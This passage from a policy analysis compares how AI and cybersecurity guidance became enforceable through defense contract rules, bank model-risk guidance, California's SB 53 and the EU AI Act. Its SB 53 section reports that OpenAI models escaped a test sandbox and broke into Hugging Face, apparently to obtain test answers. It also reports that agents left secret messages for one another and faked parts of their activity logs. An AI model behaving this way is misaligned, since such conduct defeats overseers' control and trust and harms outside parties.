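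Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* describes the appeals decision as based on a broad reading of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act and suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. Such caution could affect safety as well as speech, since outsiders learned of the disagreement over weapons and surveillance largely because Anthropic talked about it.

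The majority's reasoning is also awkward for safety policy. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw after release has to change the model, add a filter or withdraw it, and each of these influences a system that the customer already uses. The Generative AI Profile says organizations should be able to deactivate a system when necessary, but it doesn't say which organization should have that ability when one company builds a model and a military runs it. The Pentagon's position is that the vendor shouldn't have it.

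GSA's March draft appeared shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft's license for any lawful purpose and its ban on refusals would have settled the same argument in the government's favor, in civilian contracts as well as military ones. The dispute probably didn't prompt the clause, since Holland & Knight date an earlier version to January, but it may explain those two terms. GSA dropped them within about three months, after contractors in general had objected, whereas Anthropic, negotiating alone, had not persuaded the Pentagon to accept two narrower limits.

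Not all civilian agencies followed the Pentagon, either. In September 2026, GSA's website still listed a deal offering them Claude for $1 per user, and Will (2026) reported in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* that the deal would run until October 31.

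## Older precedents in cybersecurity and banking

GSA's AI clause has been compulsory for less than two months and the AI RMF is less than four years old, so neither can show what happens to government guidance over a decade. Cybersecurity and banking have longer records. NIST published a security guide for contractors in 2015, and the Pentagon has been trying to determine who follows it ever since. OMB turned another NIST guide, on writing secure software, into a form that suppliers had to sign, and later dropped the form. Bank regulators issued guidance on financial models in 2011 that carried no penalty of its own, and examiners applied it for fifteen years.

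### SP 800-171 and the contractors who graded themselves

NIST's Special Publication 800-171 covers companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. The revision the Pentagon uses today has 110 requirements. For example, a company has to ask for a second proof of identity besides a password, lock idle computers, and scan its systems for known flaws.

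NIST published the guide in June 2015, and in August the Pentagon made it binding on contractors by rewriting a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. Contractors eventually had until the end of 2017 to meet it. They accepted the requirement by signing the contract, and nobody routinely checked whether they complied.

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents to the Pentagon between March 2015 and June 2018, which led the Secretary of Defense to ask for an audit. According to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from a defense industry association, the auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) lists deficiencies at the nine in basics such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. Nine companies are too few to estimate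 a compliance rate, but if half of all contractors had been fully compliant, nine chosen at random would all fall short only about once in 500 tries.

Under an interim rule that took effect on November 30, 2020, the Pentagon then required companies to score their own compliance before they could win new contracts. A company started from 110 points and subtracted one, three or five for each requirement it didn't meet, so the worst possible score was −203. The rule applied to older contracts only if the Pentagon extended them. An audit by the DoD Inspector General (2022) traced security failures to contracting officers who had not verified whether contractors complied.

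A company's self-assigned cybersecurity score can be far from the truth. The contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company had agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case. The government had brought it under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that make false claims to get federal money. Pennsylvania State University had settled similar allegations for $1.25 million five months earlier.

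These cases are probably the strongest enforcement of SP 800-171 so far, but they depend on someone discovering the violation. The clause covers tens of thousands of companies. The inspector general conducted only five audits on the subject from 2018 to 2023 and has supported five investigations since 2022, according to the National Law Review's *DoD IG Report Provides Insight into Common Missteps When Protecting CUI* (2024).

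### CMMC and its suspension

Congress wanted more than scores, and the defense act for 2020 told the Pentagon to build a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity (Federal Register, 2024). The first version of that framework, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), would have required outside assessments of every contractor. In November 2021 the Pentagon cut it back and let companies with less sensitive information assess themselves. The Pentagon expected 35% of all defense contractors to need an outside assessment every three years for the level that matches SP 800-171, and only 2% to reach that level by self-assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

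| Date | Step | Years since publication |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | NIST publishes SP 800-171 | 0 |
| August 2015 | The Pentagon puts it into a contract clause | 0.2 |
| End of 2017 | Deadline for contractors to comply | 2.5 |
| November 2020 | Contractors must file a score to win new contracts | 5.4 |
| October 2024 | The Pentagon issues the CMMC program rule | 9.3 |
| November 2025 | Phase one begins, mostly with self-assessments | 10.4 |
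| July 2026 | The Pentagon suspends phase two, four months before it would have made outside checks general | 11.1 |

The time from publication to enforcement therefore depends on what counts as enforcement. The contract duty came after two months, penalties for false claims of compliance came after about nine years, and general outside verification is still not in place after more than eleven years.

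The suspension came on July 13, 2026, from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War. Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) gives two main reasons: costs that were driving small firms away from defense work, and a shortage of assessors. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside checks from solicitations and existing contracts, so some contracts evidently already included them. The old clause and the self-assessments remain in force.

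Third-party CMMC assessors were in short supply. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, put their number at around 100, while Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* cites more than 100,000 contractors that would ultimately have needed an assessment. On those figures, each assessor would have had to finish more than one assessment every working day.

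Estimates of the cost of certification differ widely. The Small Business Administration estimated that it could reach about $593,800 per small firm, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), and SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports a total of over $7 billion for small businesses. The Pentagon's own 2024 rule had put a small firm's assessment at roughly $105,000. It left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors had already promised to meet them by 2017. If the higher estimate includes that work, part of it is the cost of meeting an existing obligation, and a large total would be evidence that many firms had not met it.

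There is little evidence that any of this made defense networks safer. MITRE (2024), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, called independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for getting the contract clause carried out, and pointed to intrusions by outsiders since 2017. The audits support its argument that signing a clause wasn't enough, but that argument doesn't show that certification would have stopped the intruders. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, argued in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes a company on one day. Davies also objected that CMMC didn't account for the machinery on production lines, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

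Davies is right that a company can pass an assessment and be hacked the next week, but the same is true of self-assessment, which is also less reliable. In August 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted their own numbers. Two surveys that Kovacs (2026) described the same week in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* had similar results, although the firms behind them, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell compliance products and services.

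More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments favored the pause. The assessors, who stand to lose business, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules, and Davies conceded that this was unresolved. In late October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

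Part of this history is discouraging for compulsory AI testing. An assessor can check in an afternoon whether a company uses two-factor authentication, yet in eleven years the Pentagon failed to build a general system for checking 110 requirements of that sort. The GSA clause calls for vendors to report changes that weaken a model's guardrails, but there is no agreed way to measure such weakening. An AI vendor could therefore score itself more freely than MORSECORP could, and a prosecutor would find it harder to show that the score was false.

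The shortage of assessors might not recur with frontier AI, though. The Pentagon had too few assessors because it had so many contractors, and only a small number of companies develop frontier models. A few dozen competent testers could plausibly cover them all, but checking every company that uses AI would cause an even larger shortage than the Pentagon's.

### A form for software suppliers

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) describes how to write software with fewer security holes, for example by protecting the systems where programmers build it and checking code written by others. NIST published the first version in 2020. In May 2021, after hackers got into federal agencies through a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered the government to set security practices for the software it buys. NIST published the current version of the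 framework in February 2022.

In September 2022, OMB memo M-22-18 required agencies to use only software from producers that attested, in a signed statement, that they followed certain practices from the framework. OMB and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, released the attestation form eighteen months later, in March 2024. If a supplier couldn't sign, the agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). A company that signed falsely risked prosecution, but the government did not routinely inspect suppliers to catch false statements.

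The requirement was easy to remove. The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the form into the federal purchasing regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On January 23, 2026, OMB's memo M-26-05 rescinded M-22-18 and its companion. The mandate had lasted forty months on paper, but agencies had a form to collect for only the last twenty-two, and none reached the stage of verified enforcement.

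OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome". Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the further complaint that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". "Unproven" is fair, since there is no good public evidence that the signatures led to safer software. But OMB could not have known that the form had failed either, because twenty-two months is too short for a change in how companies write code to show up in the number of break-ins.

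It is more doubtful that the attestation was "burdensome." In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner, writing for the software security industry group SAFECode, says the group didn't find it especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only a subset of the SSDF, and Lipner thinks any organization with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the framework anyway. Small suppliers without such programs may well have struggled, and they are also the ones whose habits the form might have changed. For other suppliers, the form took little effort partly because it required nothing new.

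OMB still allows the practices. Agencies must now set their own assurance requirements according to risk and keep inventories of their software, and they may still use the old form. Some agencies will probably ask for a great deal and others for nothing, which a supplier to several departments may find more annoying than one common form.

The framework also has an AI companion, SP 800-218A, which NIST released in July 2024 alongside the Generative AI Profile, under the same executive order. The companion recommends tasks that ordinary software doesn't need, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine what the model does) from theft or tampering. It also recommends checking training data for signs of poisoning, meaning planted examples that teach a model to misbehave.

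SP 800-218A came out four months after the supplier form, which did not cover it, and OMB withdrew the form before adding anything about AI. Unfortunately, this meant the AI companion never had the backing that the form briefly gave the SSDF, though its subject is easier to inspect than that of most AI guidance. An outsider can find out who has access to a model's weights, but can't yet tell with the same confidence whether the model will refuse a dangerous request however it is worded. The form's withdrawal is probably the part of the SSDF's history most relevant to AI, because it shows that a rule based on a memo and a signature can disappear before anyone measures its effects.

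### Bank examiners and SR 11-7

Banks use mathematical models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and estimate how much they could lose in a bad week. On April 4, 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on what can go wrong with these models. The Federal Reserve's version is called SR 11-7, after its series of supervisory letters.

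In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to keep an inventory of their models, test each one before use, and review each at least once a year. Banks were generally to have each model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its success. The regulators called the central idea "effective challenge", meaning that critics need the expertise to find a flaw, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the bank to get it fixed.

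SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank did not break the law merely by departing from it. Its force came from bank examiners, who visit banks and are assigned to the largest ones all year. An examiner who finds that nobody has validated an important credit model can write this up as a "matter requiring attention", which the bank's board has to see corrected. Unresolved findings can lower the bank's confidential rating, and a poor rating can delay a merger. The Federal Reserve also looked at the largest banks' models in its annual stress tests, and for most of the 2010s it could block their dividends because of weak capital planning.

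This arrangement has affected practice more deeply than the AI RMF has so far, though the evidence is partly indirect. In 2011 the regulators wrote that banks "should maintain" a comprehensive set of information on their models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) uses nearly identical words but describes maintaining one as "common industry practice". The big banks may have kept such lists before 2011, but the shift from recommending the practice to calling it common suggests that the earlier guidance probably had some effect.

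It is less clear whether the models improved. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase adopted a new risk model for a portfolio of credit derivatives that it ran from London. Staff copied figures between spreadsheets by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average. The bank later said this mistake made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. It lost about $6 billion on the portfolio. In January 2013 the OCC ordered improvements and cited the way the bank developed and introduced its models as one of its unsafe practices.

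One disaster so soon after publication doesn't show that the guidance failed, and the disaster may have helped examiners insist on the guidance afterwards. But examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't compare banks that took them seriously with banks that didn't. The 2026 guidance attributes its changes to fifteen years of "supervisory experience and industry feedback" and gives no figures on failures prevented or money spent. The cost must have been considerable, because a bank with hundreds of models needs a permanent staff of validators.

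On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which claims much less authority. It sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that regulators may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

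So an examiner can't write that a bank departed from SR 26-2, but can write that it is unsafe to approve mortgages with a model that nobody has tested. The legal position had been much the same since 2021, when the regulators adopted general rules stating that guidance doesn't have the force of law. The sentence on the second page probably affects behavior more than law. A bank's lawyer can now point to it when an examiner objects to a practice that isn't plainly unsafe, and an examiner who expects that argument might not raise the objection.

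People disagree about whether this is a loss. Guidance that examiners enforce lets a regulator respond to new kinds of model without years of rulemaking, and it leaves room for judgment about a particular bank. It also lets officials impose duties in private meetings, without following the procedure Congress set for rules. Davis Polk's *Visual memo* (2026), from a law firm that advises banks, describes the replacement as more principles-based. The new guidance drops the yearly review and bases how often a bank validates a model on the model's purpose and importance. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the FDIC had applied the old version to banks with more than $1 billion.

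SR 26-2 applies to AI models but excludes generative AI and agentic AI (which can carry out tasks on its own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) lists the exclusion among the main changes. The guidance would cover the loan-scoring model at Simons and Broniatowski's simulated lender but not the copilot.

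The line falls there for a technical reason. A validator can check a credit model's predictions against what borrowers later did, which SR 26-2 calls outcomes analysis, but a copilot's summary of an application has no comparable outcome to check it against.

Effective challenge doesn't require a standard test, however, and this may be the most useful lesson AI policy could take from banking. A competent, independent critic can ask why a developer believes a model is safe, read the evidence, and refuse to accept it. SR 11-7 worked through such critics, even where they had no passing score to apply. It also relied on a regulator that could inspect the bank on site, read its files and take action against it. Most American AI developers have no supervisor with comparable powers, and copying the text of SR 11-7 into an AI framework would not create one.

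## The California frontier AI report and the law that followed

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned an expert report on frontier AI. Unlike SR 11-7, the report was not enforced by examiners, so it could bind nobody without a new statute. The legislature passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and Newsom signed it fifteen weeks after the final report. Before passing it, legislators removed most of the outside checking that the experts had recommended. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it.

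### A veto, then a panel

In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, written by state Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took at least 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a model caused serious harm, its developer could have owed a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

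According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", and OpenAI's leaders also opposed it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He wanted a solution informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

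Newsom then asked for a report from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute. Their group circulated a draft on March 18, 2025 and published the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It argues that developers know the most about their models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and arrange for someone else to check it. The group took no position on any bill.

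### From recommendations to bill text

Wiener already had a bill for 2025, SB 53, which dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. Both ideas came from SB 1047. The Senate had passed SB 53 by a vote of 37–0. On July 9, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that, as the title of his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* suggests, turned it into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies. The official subject line at a committee hearing a week later still mentioned only CalCompute, foundation models and whistleblowers.

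Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and quoted passages from the report next to the matching provisions. Comparing their September analysis with the committee's July analysis shows what happened to each recommendation.

| The experts' recommendation | The bill in July 2025 | The law Newsom signed |
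|---|---|---|
| Developers disclose their safety practices and tests | Publish a safety protocol, a report on each model, and assessments of risks from internal use | Large developers publish a framework and reports, but send summaries of internal-use risks to the state confidentially |
| Outside evaluators check the claims | Yearly audits from 2030, added by the committee | Developers describe how they use outside assessors, with no audit requirement |
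| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents |
| Developers must report incidents, and users may | Report to the attorney general within 15 days, with public reports allowed | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, with public reports allowed but a narrower definition of an incident |
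| Thresholds that can change with the technology | The attorney general could redefine the covered developers by regulation | The Department of Technology recommends changes, and the legislature decides |

The table does not show all the cuts. Between July and September, legislators also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the fuller duties from $100 million to $500 million. For a company just above that threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Committee staff attributed the changes to "opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, links the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

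Two of the experts' ideas don't appear in the committee's summary of the final bill. One is a safe harbor that would legally protect outside researchers who evaluate a company's models without its permission. The other is disclosure of how developers acquire their training data.

Some of the cuts may have been reasonable. Few firms could audit a frontier developer in 2025, and a small auditing industry paid by the developers it audited might have produced mostly reassuring paperwork. But the committee had already dealt with the shortage of auditors by postponing the audits to 2030, and a fixed date would have given firms a reason to train more. Without audits, the state has to trust a developer's account unless a whistleblower or an accident shows that it is wrong.

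*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticizes the late change to the whistleblower rules. If an engineer who builds test software notices that a model keeps escaping from its test environment, SB 53 might not protect a warning to the attorney general, because assessing that danger isn't the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of a legal violation, but a dangerous experiment may not violate any law.

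### How much of the law the report caused

The idea of making developers publish their safety plans predates the experts' report. SB 1047 would have given the public redacted copies, and Bommasani and colleagues cited bills in Illinois and New York that would have required developers to publish safety protocols and undergo yearly audits. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the turn toward transparency in several states partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Wiener would probably have returned with a narrower bill even if Newsom had not convened the panel.

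The panel probably wasn't responsible for narrowing the bill, either. Wiener's July amendments, which drew on its recommendations, greatly expanded SB 53. The September cuts went against the panel's advice on outside evaluation and did little to carry out its advice on flexible thresholds.

The best argument that the report had influence is that it made the law easier for Newsom to sign. He had vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and his own experts had since supplied some. He could now approve a frontier AI law without admitting that the veto was a mistake. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill "that he would sign" (*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

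Both men had reasons to credit the report, which let Newsom present his veto as a step toward a better law and let Wiener hold him to his own panel's advice. Newsom's office wrote in its signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that the law "builds on" the report. Committee staff were more measured in the body of their analysis, writing that the bill "incorporates some" of the recommendations and naming SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as other inspirations.

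The report may have had only a limited effect on Newsom's decision to sign SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 focused only on the largest models, but SB 53 does the same. The main difference is that SB 53 puts a lighter burden on developers, with no shutdown requirement, no auditors, no new regulator and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Newsom might have signed a bill that light without the report, although he would have had more trouble explaining why.

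The report's influence on the text of SB 53 is clearest in incident reporting. The panel recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 has both. SB 1047 already had reporting rules, so the panel can more easily claim credit for the combination than for incident reporting itself.

### What the developers published

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. A large frontier developer must now write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The state doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework, but it can penalize a developer that breaks its own promises or misleads the public about them.

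For example, a developer might promise to have outside biologists test whether each new model could help someone make weapons before releasing it. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer skips the test, but to drop the promise from its framework, the developer only has to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this point and adds that a company could in effect declare the risks unimportant and do almost nothing about them.

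That concern has since come up in practice. In July 2026 KQED reported the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 doesn't prevent this, but it does require a developer to publish the change and explain it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey still considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a fair argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but it is less persuasive against requiring an adequate plan of some kind, as SB 1047 tried to do.

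Most of the published material probably describes what the companies were already doing. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies predate even the Generative AI Profile, Google DeepMind released a framework in 2024, and Meta released one in early 2025. When Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance framework in December 2025, it wrote that much of it came from practices it had followed for years. The law also lets developers meet the requirement for a report on each model through the system cards they usually publish anyway.

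Companies seem more likely to have changed something internally because of the duties to send the state summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months, and to run an anonymous channel for worried employees. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the summaries are confidential. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

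The law uses the same open-ended terms as the Illinois frontier bills to require that each framework describe how the developer incorporates outside standards. A developer could presumably comply by writing a paragraph that mentions the AI RMF and explains why the developer's own methods suit frontier models better.

The Office of Emergency Services has a stronger power to adopt regulations that designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply, provided the document is at least as strict as SB 53 and is intended to address catastrophic risk. A voluntary federal guide could therefore gain legal force in California without Congress acting. The AI RMF seems a poor candidate because its outcomes are too general to be as strict as a reporting deadline.

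### The Hugging Face hack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

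Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
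- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so the third kind didn't apply. The July 2025 version of the bill also covered loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". Hugging Face presumably spent money repairing its systems, so a lawyer could have argued that the earlier wording required a report. Legislators removed the property wording in the same round of changes that cut the audits.

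Snow's reading of the fourth kind is also open to question. According to Mission Local, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even so, the state would also have had to show a material increase in the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and reasonable officials could disagree about that.

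Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that the bill's audits could have helped prevent it. Both backed the bill, which was vetoed, so they have an interest in making these claims. The audits would at least have given outsiders a right of access. Instead, METR and Redwood Research investigated on OpenAI's terms, covering only eighteen days and agreeing not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked.

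Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed breakouts too, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these incidents triggered the law. Several contributors to the 2025 report co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which conceded in November that California needs stronger evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One co-writer, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. The office's first public summary of incident reports is not due until January 1, 2027, so nobody outside the state government knows how many developers have filed.

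### A lawsuit under older laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on November 16. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and doesn't mention SB 53.

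Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal safety policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which resembles an SB 53 case. But nuisance law probably suits his purpose better, because a court can order a company to remove a danger, while SB 53's main sanction is a fine. SB 53 may still matter, because California's unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other laws.

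OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that the incident reporting system had not made public. Bonta accuses the company of withholding the details.

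States without a frontier AI law have acted too. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation under the state's consumer protection law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June. If Alabama can investigate the same hack without a law like SB 53, then SB 53 has added little to California's power to punish it. The law's value would have to come from getting the state earlier warning, and in this case the state got no warning through it. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to toughen the law.

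### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started separately from the California report. The legislature passed a version in 2025 that required developers to have reasonable safety protocols, the kind of minimum standard that SB 53 lacks. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature accept an amendment she had negotiated, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

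New York's amended RAISE Act closely resembles California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws as identical in scope apart from a few qualifiers, such as New York's exemption for academic research at accredited colleges. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes both as centered on published risk frameworks and incident reports, and credits New York with avoiding a patchwork of conflicting state rules. Carnegie isn't a neutral judge of the California panel's success, because Cuéllar ran Carnegie while co-leading the panel.

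New York's lawmakers therefore seem to have copied California's statute more than the experts' report. The statute had already left out the audits and the broader whistleblower protection. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. In this way, one state's compromise can spread to places where nobody has read the original recommendations, although developers benefit from having one set of duties to meet.

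### Federal attempts to override state laws

SB 53 prevents California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and federal policymakers have tried to impose similar limits on the states. In 2025, Congress rejected a first proposal to ban state AI regulation. Supporters then tried to add a ban to the annual defense bill, and Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general in opposing it. He also objected when the Federal Communications Commission began exploring whether it could override state AI rules, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

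In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so the administration needs a judge or Congress to do it. The department's first target was Colorado, which soon repealed its act. SB 53 gives challengers fewer grounds, because it requires disclosure and doesn't tell developers how their models should treat different groups. Challengers could still argue that forcing a company to publish its views on catastrophic risk violates free speech.

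As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not passed the comprehensive AI bill before it, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the state laws remained in effect. A federal law modeled on SB 53 that also barred stricter state rules would extend the requirement to publish frameworks nationwide, but it would prevent California from restoring the audits that its own experts had recommended.

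## European expert guidelines, the AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union has a comprehensive AI law, which the US Congress has not passed. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI sold or used in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine developers that break the Act's rules on the most capable models. Experts working for the Commission wrote ethics guidelines, published in 2019 when the EU had no AI law, and a code of practice that the Act called for, published in 2025. The code is for developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots.

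### Guidelines before a law

In June 2018, the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from companies, universities and civil society. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text on April 8, 2019. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements for achieving this.

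The voluntary guidelines also contained an optional list of questions that developers and users of AI could ask themselves. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describes a plan to pilot the list that summer and revise it in early 2020.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its strictest duties for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending or policing, and AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product. These duties match the guidelines closely in some places and barely at all in others.

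| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk AI in the Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, and suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for training data, with privacy left mainly to the GDPR |
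| Transparency | Automatic logs, and instructions for companies that use the system |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks of the data for bias, but no general duty to be fair |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None, though companies may adopt voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Technical records, quality management and an assessment before sale |

The evidence that the guidelines influenced the Act is unusually direct because it comes from the Commission, which drafted the high-risk requirements. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission wrote that it had derived these requirements from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had piloted. It had some reason to flatter its own expert group, but the table supports its account on most points. Recital 27 of the final Act also lists all seven of the guidelines' requirements, but it calls them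 non-binding, and a recital explains a law's purpose without imposing duties.

The guidelines probably didn't cause the EU to legislate, though. Ursula von der Leyen promised an AI law in July 2019, while she was seeking the Commission presidency. The Act's mechanisms, such as assessments before sale and market inspectors, come from older EU product safety law. In its impact assessment, the Commission compared options that included a voluntary labeling scheme, and preferred binding rules for high-risk AI with voluntary codes for everything else. The experts supplied many of the subjects the Act covers, but the decision to attach penalties came from elsewhere.

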